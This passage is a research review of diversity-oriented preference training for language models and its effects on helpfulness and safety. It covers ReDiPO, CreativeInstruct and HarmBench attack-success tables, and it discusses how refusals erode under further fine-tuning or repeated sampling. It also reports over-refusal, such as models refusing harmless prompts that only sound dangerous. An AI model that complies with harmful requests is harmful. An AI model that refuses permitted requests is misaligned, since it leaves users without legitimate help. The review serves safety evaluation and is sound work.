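| Pairs chosen at random | 6.956 | 83.2% | 0.131 |
| No quality filter | 6.706 | 83.2% | 0.139 |
| No tolerance band | 6.890 | 82.3% | 0.137 |
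| No rewriting | 6.812 | 82.6% | 0.137 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.050 (6.956 elsewhere) | 84.3% | 0.140 |

Samuel and colleagues conclude that the quality filter and the band protect instruction following. Removing either one lowered the MTBench grade, but only slightly. The paper reports two different grades for the full method, so the drop from removing the filter is either 0.34 or 0.25, and the drop from removing the band is smaller. None of these drops exceeds the uncertainty on a single grade. If the lower grade for the full method is right, the method only ties with random pairing.

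The evidence is therefore slightly better for the filter than for the band, but neither effect is established. MoDA loses accuracy without its floor, which is stronger evidence that a floor matters.

### Counting only the good answers

Whether more variety is worth lower quality depends partly on how many answers the user will read. A user who asks once gets a worse answer on average and doesn't benefit from the variety. When a user asks the same question ten times, the number of good, distinct answers is a better measure of helpfulness.

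Shypula and colleagues measured diversity among valid outputs, which they call effective semantic diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and drew 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

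With a quality check applied, preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity than models trained only by imitation, by 0.77 standard deviations on programs and 1.54 on stories. For stories, a language model judged both quality and similarity. Without the quality check, story diversity fell by 2.39 standard deviations. The check for programs is lenient because a program that runs passes even if it does nothing useful.

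An instruct model that already answers well can't raise its share of valid answers much, so increasing variety is an easier way to give users more useful answers. ReDiPO more than doubled the number of distinct answers Qwen gave on NoveltyBench. Even if all the instruct model's answers were good, ReDiPO would produce as many good distinct answers if only 43% of its distinct answers were good.

Variety can raise measured quality when a program picks out the correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo's Think model solved 87.7% of HumanEval's programming problems with one attempt, while the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the Instruct model solved 98.2% and the Think model 95.7%, because the Think model's extra attempts mostly repeated the same solutions.

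### CreativeInstruct

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) report in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* that their method increases variety without reducing quality. A base model and an instruct model first write texts together. The base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible, and the instruct model supplies the rest, including the punctuation. The researchers put markers around the base model's passages and train the instruct model to imitate 12,000 of these texts, markers included. The trained model then generates its own markers to show where a "creative" passage begins.

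The table shows scores for stories before and after training. The Vendi score measures variety. A language model rated relevance and coherence from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on human preferences rated the writing from 1 to 10.

| Model | Vendi score | Relevance | Coherence | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.91 → 4.75 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.68 → 4.17 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
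| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.36 → 3.36 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.26 → 3.93 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.52 → 3.29 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Writing quality rose on four of the five models, but relevance and coherence fell on all five. The stories were often better written but followed the request less closely, which made them less helpful if the user wanted something specific.

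Qwen3-32B, the one model whose writing got worse, also lost the most relevance. It has no public base version, so Sahu and colleagues trained it on texts from the older Qwen2.5-32B models. One case proves little, but it fits the other evidence that text from outside sources is riskier.

The markers also helped. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.76 for relevance when trained on the same kind of text without them, compared with 3.84 with them.

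Human readers found the trained LLaMA model's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. They also judged quality, but agreed with one another less often than expected by chance, so the researchers left those judgements out.

The clearest benefit was in mathematics. Sahu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, the ordinary one and the CreativeInstruct one, with the same reinforcement learning. On AMC, a set of competition problems not in the training data, the ordinary version improved from 43.2% to 43.8% and the CreativeInstruct version from 42.8% to 47.8%. On MATH, which resembled the training problems, both gained 3.5 points.

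### Conditions that predict a cost

Whether more variety reduces helpfulness depends on the type of prompt, because different answers to a factual question are usually wrong. Jain and colleagues asked models for several "different" or "diverse" answers to questions with one correct answer and got about two answers on average. When they first had the models identify the type of task and then told them what should vary, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to one answer.

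They also argue that much of the apparent trade-off comes from poor measures. For GPT-4o, the trade-off was large when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by reward scores, but negligible when they counted meaningful differences and graded quality against a checklist written for each prompt. They changed both measures at once, so the comparison does not show which one mattered, and a five-point checklist can miss small losses in quality. The trade-off remained more noticeable for open-weight models, which identified the type of task correctly only about half the time, compared with 85% for the commercial models.

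Breaking strict format rules is a separate risk, because a prompt can invite varied content and still set a word limit. LLaMA lost IFEval accuracy under all three training methods while its Arena-Hard score barely changed, so a developer who looked only at general preference scores would have missed the drop. Format rules are easy to protect, since a program can reject any answer that breaks one before it enters a preference pair.

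Of the four conditions, the source of the chosen texts probably predicts the largest losses, although no experiment has isolated it. Lacking a quality floor is most dangerous when the reward for diversity is strong. The risk is lowest when the prompt is open-ended, the format demands are loose, and the model learns from its own answers with a floor that removes the bad ones. DivPO's results on AlpacaEval fit this pattern, since its win rate held up until the threshold became very lax.

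## When does more variety cost safety?

Developers want an assistant to refuse dangerous requests every time, even if they also want variety in its creative writing. Training that makes unusual answers more likely could weaken refusals, because the unusual answer to a harmful request is to comply. ReDiPO's main results show no weakening, but its safety test could have missed it.

### Why refusals might be fragile

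Refusals are much more alike than other answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two instruct models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to the harmless instructions and in more than 20% of answers to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

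The researchers argue that models learn and lose stock refusals easily. They trained a model on harmful requests paired with one fixed refusal, with one fixed but unrelated sentence, or with a safe answer written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and repeated them for harmful requests it had not seen, so learning to refuse looked much like learning to recite any other sentence.

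They then tested how long safe behaviour lasts by training each safety-trained model on 10,000 more instructions, all harmless. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge rated 3 or higher on a five-point scale of harm.

| Model | Safe answers used in training | After safety training | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
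| | Written for each request | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| | Written for each request | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| | Written for each request | 28.8% | 58.7% |

The request-specific answers, which explained why a request was harmful, made all three models safer at both points. Safety still eroded, and on Qwen2.5-7B the harmful share rose slightly more with these answers than with fixed refusals. These were base models whose training included only 1,000 safe answers to harmful requests, so a released instruct model's refusals may hold up better.

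Varying the wording of safe answers may help safety, but the model must still consistently withhold harmful help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced one stock refusal in its training data with 15 different phrasings and kept the explanations that followed. The trained models then answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Training on the explanations alone, with no refusal sentence, worked even better.

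### Different prompts, same weights

Adding variety is less of a threat to safety if the two concern different prompts. Dhingra sorts tasks by whether variation helps or harms, and puts creative writing and safety at opposite ends. A game designer wants many different monsters, but a request for a weapon doesn't call for several different responses. On this view, a developer who adds variety only for creative prompts would not change the model's refusals.

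Dhingra also explains why this separation is incomplete. Some prompts, such as the earlier question about chronic pain, call for both variety and consistency. Training for one aim can also change a model's answers to every kind of prompt, because they all depend on the same weights. Dhingra cites research that attributes some of the loss of creative variety to safety training. The concern is that diversity training could similarly weaken safety.

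The examples in the ReDiPO paper fit the more optimistic view. The trained models gave more varied responses to open-ended prompts but still began their refusals with stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that request". Samuel and colleagues chose these examples to show cases where ReDiPO refused and other methods complied, so the full counts are better evidence.

### HarmBench results on the main data

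The reported attack success rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 240 requests. The table gives those numbers, with the rates in brackets.

| Model | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 99 (41.3%) | 133 (55.4%) | 126 (52.5%) |
| Instruct | 10 (4.2%) | 25 (10.4%) | 54 (22.5%) |
| DPO | 15 (6.3%) | 22 (9.2%) | 88 (36.7%) |
| DivPO | 12 (5.0%) | 22 (9.2%) | 60 (25.0%) |
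| ReDiPO | 7 (2.9%) | 20 (8.3%) | 46 (19.2%) |

ReDiPO had the lowest rate on all three models, but it improved on the instruct models by only three, five and eight requests. The 95% interval for the LLaMA instruct model alone is about 12 requests either way.

Samuel and colleagues also counted the requests where training changed whether the answer was safe. In each cell of the next table, the first number is how many of the instruct model's safe answers became unsafe, and the second is how many of its unsafe answers became safe.

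| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 40 / 4 |
| DivPO | 1 / 1 | 4 / 6 | 23 / 17 |
| ReDiPO | 1 / 4 | 4 / 9 | 7 / 15 |

Across the three models, ReDiPO made 28 unsafe answers safe and 12 safe answers unsafe. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. This is some evidence that ReDiPO improved safety, although the three models answered the same requests and Samuel and colleagues trained each one only once.

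The sweep over tolerance settings on OLMo weakens the case for a safety improvement. Across the nine settings, the number of unsafe answers ranged from 20 to 27 and averaged 24, against 25 for the instruct model. The setting used in the main experiments happened to give the lowest number. Widening the tolerance band from 1 to 6 had no clear effect on safety.

For five of the six DPO and DivPO models, the changes in the second table do not add up to the difference in attack success rates, although ReDiPO's do. The discrepancies are one to four requests, about the size of ReDiPO's gains on Qwen and OLMo. The main results are good evidence that ReDiPO caused no large loss of safety on this test, but weak evidence that it made the models safer.

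Samuel and colleagues partly credit the safety filter with preserving alignment, but none of their ablations removes it. The filter dropped only 1% to 2% of the answers and could do little to teach the model refusal, because the training prompts were harmless. The rule for choosing which saved copy of a model to test was loose, allowing the share of safe answers on 100 similar prompts to fall by up to 15 percentage points.

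### Refusing too much, and borderline answers

A model's attack success rate can fall because it refuses more requests of every kind. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a model that refused 100% of HarmBench's harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless material. Its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound dangerous, rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Other models in the study refused fewer harmful requests after such fine-tuning.

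Samuel and colleagues did not report a test of excessive refusal. ReDiPO's steady Arena-Hard scores make it unlikely that the models began refusing ordinary requests, but Arena-Hard is not designed to catch refusals of requests that merely sound dangerous. The HarmBench rate can't show whether those refusals increased either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no relationship between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

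The same audit found that the measured rate of harmful compliance depends strongly on the judge when answers are borderline. This may matter for DivPO on LLaMA, whose HarmBench answers averaged 170 words, compared with 60 for the instruct model, while its attack success rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Many of the extra words may come from partial or hedged answers. In one printed case, the DivPO model advised against writing a deceptive email and then wrote a harmless one. A different judge might label some of these answers differently, and a few changed labels would be enough to reverse the small differences between methods.

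### Losing safety without any push for diversity

Plain DPO, which does nothing to favour variety, reduced safety the most in the main results. On LLaMA, it made 40 safe answers unsafe, and the attack success rate rose from 22.5% to 36.7%. DivPO made 23 safe answers unsafe, and ReDiPO made 7. All three methods used the same harmless prompts and the same number of training steps.

Further training on harmless prompts can therefore weaken refusals by itself. Experiments by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also suggest this, although they trained on harmless prompts by imitation rather than with preference pairs. If safety falls after diversity training, a developer can compare the model with one trained on the same prompts without the diversity labels to see whether the labels contributed.

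How DPO's pairs were chosen may also have contributed. Samuel and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest differences in instruction-following reward, so the model learned to prefer answers that did what the prompt asked. That preference could carry over to harmful prompts. ReDiPO matches the answers in each pair on this reward, so it teaches the preference much less.

This explanation fits the LLaMA results, but there is little evidence for it in the other models. The same DPO recipe produced five more unsafe answers on Qwen and three fewer on OLMo. Removing ReDiPO's tolerance band on OLMo allowed larger reward gaps and raised the number of unsafe answers from 20 to 23. Before the extra training, LLaMA already complied with far more harmful requests than the other two instruct models, so its refusals may simply have been easier to weaken.

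### A worse result with story prompts

When Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on story prompts instead, ReDiPO raised the number of unsafe answers from 10 to 18, or from 4.2% to 7.5%. This rise is within the test's uncertainty, but so was the fall of eight on LLaMA, so it would be inconsistent to count the LLaMA result as a benefit of ReDiPO without counting this one as a harm.

The same model gave 7 unsafe answers after ReDiPO training on the general prompts. The gap between 7 and 18 is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests that the choice of training prompts affects safety. Fiction often deals with violence and crime, so a model trained on it may learn to treat some harmful requests as writing tasks, though no experiment has tested this.

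DDPO, which gives unusual winning stories more weight in training, did much worse. Its model gave 71 unsafe answers (29.6%), about two thirds of the way from the instruct model's 10 to the base model's 99. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. But as with DDPO's loss of helpfulness, the cause may be the Reddit stories or the model's starting point rather than the weighting. ReDiPO's training answers had also passed a safety filter. If the DDPO model started from the base version, it became safer during training.

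### One answer for safety, ten for diversity

Samuel and colleagues tested safety using one answer per request with random sampling switched off, as they did in most of their helpfulness tests. To test diversity, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1.0, with no restriction on unlikely words. They therefore tested safety in the setting where the models are least likely to say anything unusual.

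Suppose an instruct model refuses a certain request 99.9% of the time, and diversity training lowers that to 97%. With random sampling off, both models would probably refuse, and HarmBench would show no change. If each model answers $k$ times and each answer has an independent probability $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten is 9.6%. That chance is 1% for the first model and 26% for the second.

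The effect of repeated sampling also depends on how the risk is spread across requests. In each row of the table below, 1% of all answers are unsafe. The last column assumes that with sampling off, the model gives whichever kind of answer, safe or unsafe, is more likely.

| Where the unsafe answers occur | Requests with an unsafe answer in ten tries | Unsafe rate with sampling off |
|---|---|---|
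| Every request, 1% of the time | 9.6% | 0% |
| One request in ten, 10% of the time | 6.5% | 0% |
| One request in a hundred, every time | 1% | 1% |

A test with one deterministic answer detects only the last case. Diversity training is more likely to produce the first two, because it makes uncommon answers more common without necessarily replacing the most common one.

No published study appears to have tested the safety of a diversity-trained model by sampling several answers to each request. The closest evidence comes from ordinary instruct models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four of these models 876 harmful requests, including 385 from HarmBench. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. When LLaMA-3.1-8B answered each request five times at a temperature of 1.0, its answers received more than one label for 23.6% of requests.

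The average rate of full compliance did not rise with temperature. It was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, though Larsen suggests this may be partly because answers were less coherent. The average can stay steady even when the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with the same request. Responses were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for requests about self-harm.

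Even with random sampling off, 5.1% of LLaMA's labels changed across five runs because of small numerical differences in the computation and occasional inconsistency in the judge. At that rate, about 12 of 240 requests would change labels. Labels change more easily with Larsen's three categories than with HarmBench's two, but repeating ReDiPO's safety test could still shift its results by a few requests.

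In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested only prompts that a model refused with sampling off, and sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.0. The share of prompts with at least one answer that was not a refusal ranged from 3% for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are not rates of harm, because some of the prompts were harmless and an answer can be safe without being a refusal.

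The LLaMA result also shows why the simple formula can overstate the risk. About 1.3% of its individual answers to these prompts were not clear refusals. If that chance had been the same for every prompt, about 12% of prompts would have had at least one such answer in ten tries. The actual share was 3%, so the failures were concentrated on a small number of prompts. However, Howard and colleagues restricted LLaMA's sampling to more likely words, and Samuel and colleagues did not do this in their diversity test.

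A researcher could test whether diversity training adds to this risk by drawing ten answers to each HarmBench request from both the instruct and ReDiPO versions of the same model, using the NoveltyBench settings. They would then compare the share of requests that got at least one unsafe answer. With 240 requests, the test needs only 2,400 answers per model.

Developers can also protect refusals while the model is answering. Howard and colleagues propose that the model begin each answer with random sampling off. If that answer is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise the system discards it and samples at random as usual. The check is quick because refusals begin so similarly. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

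At a temperature of 1.0, the method reduced the share of refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten answers from 17% to 10% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 7% to 1% on Gemma-4-12B. It added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts, nearly all of which still used ordinary random sampling. A developer could combine the method with a model trained for diversity, but it would give no protection on requests where that model's most likely answer already complies.
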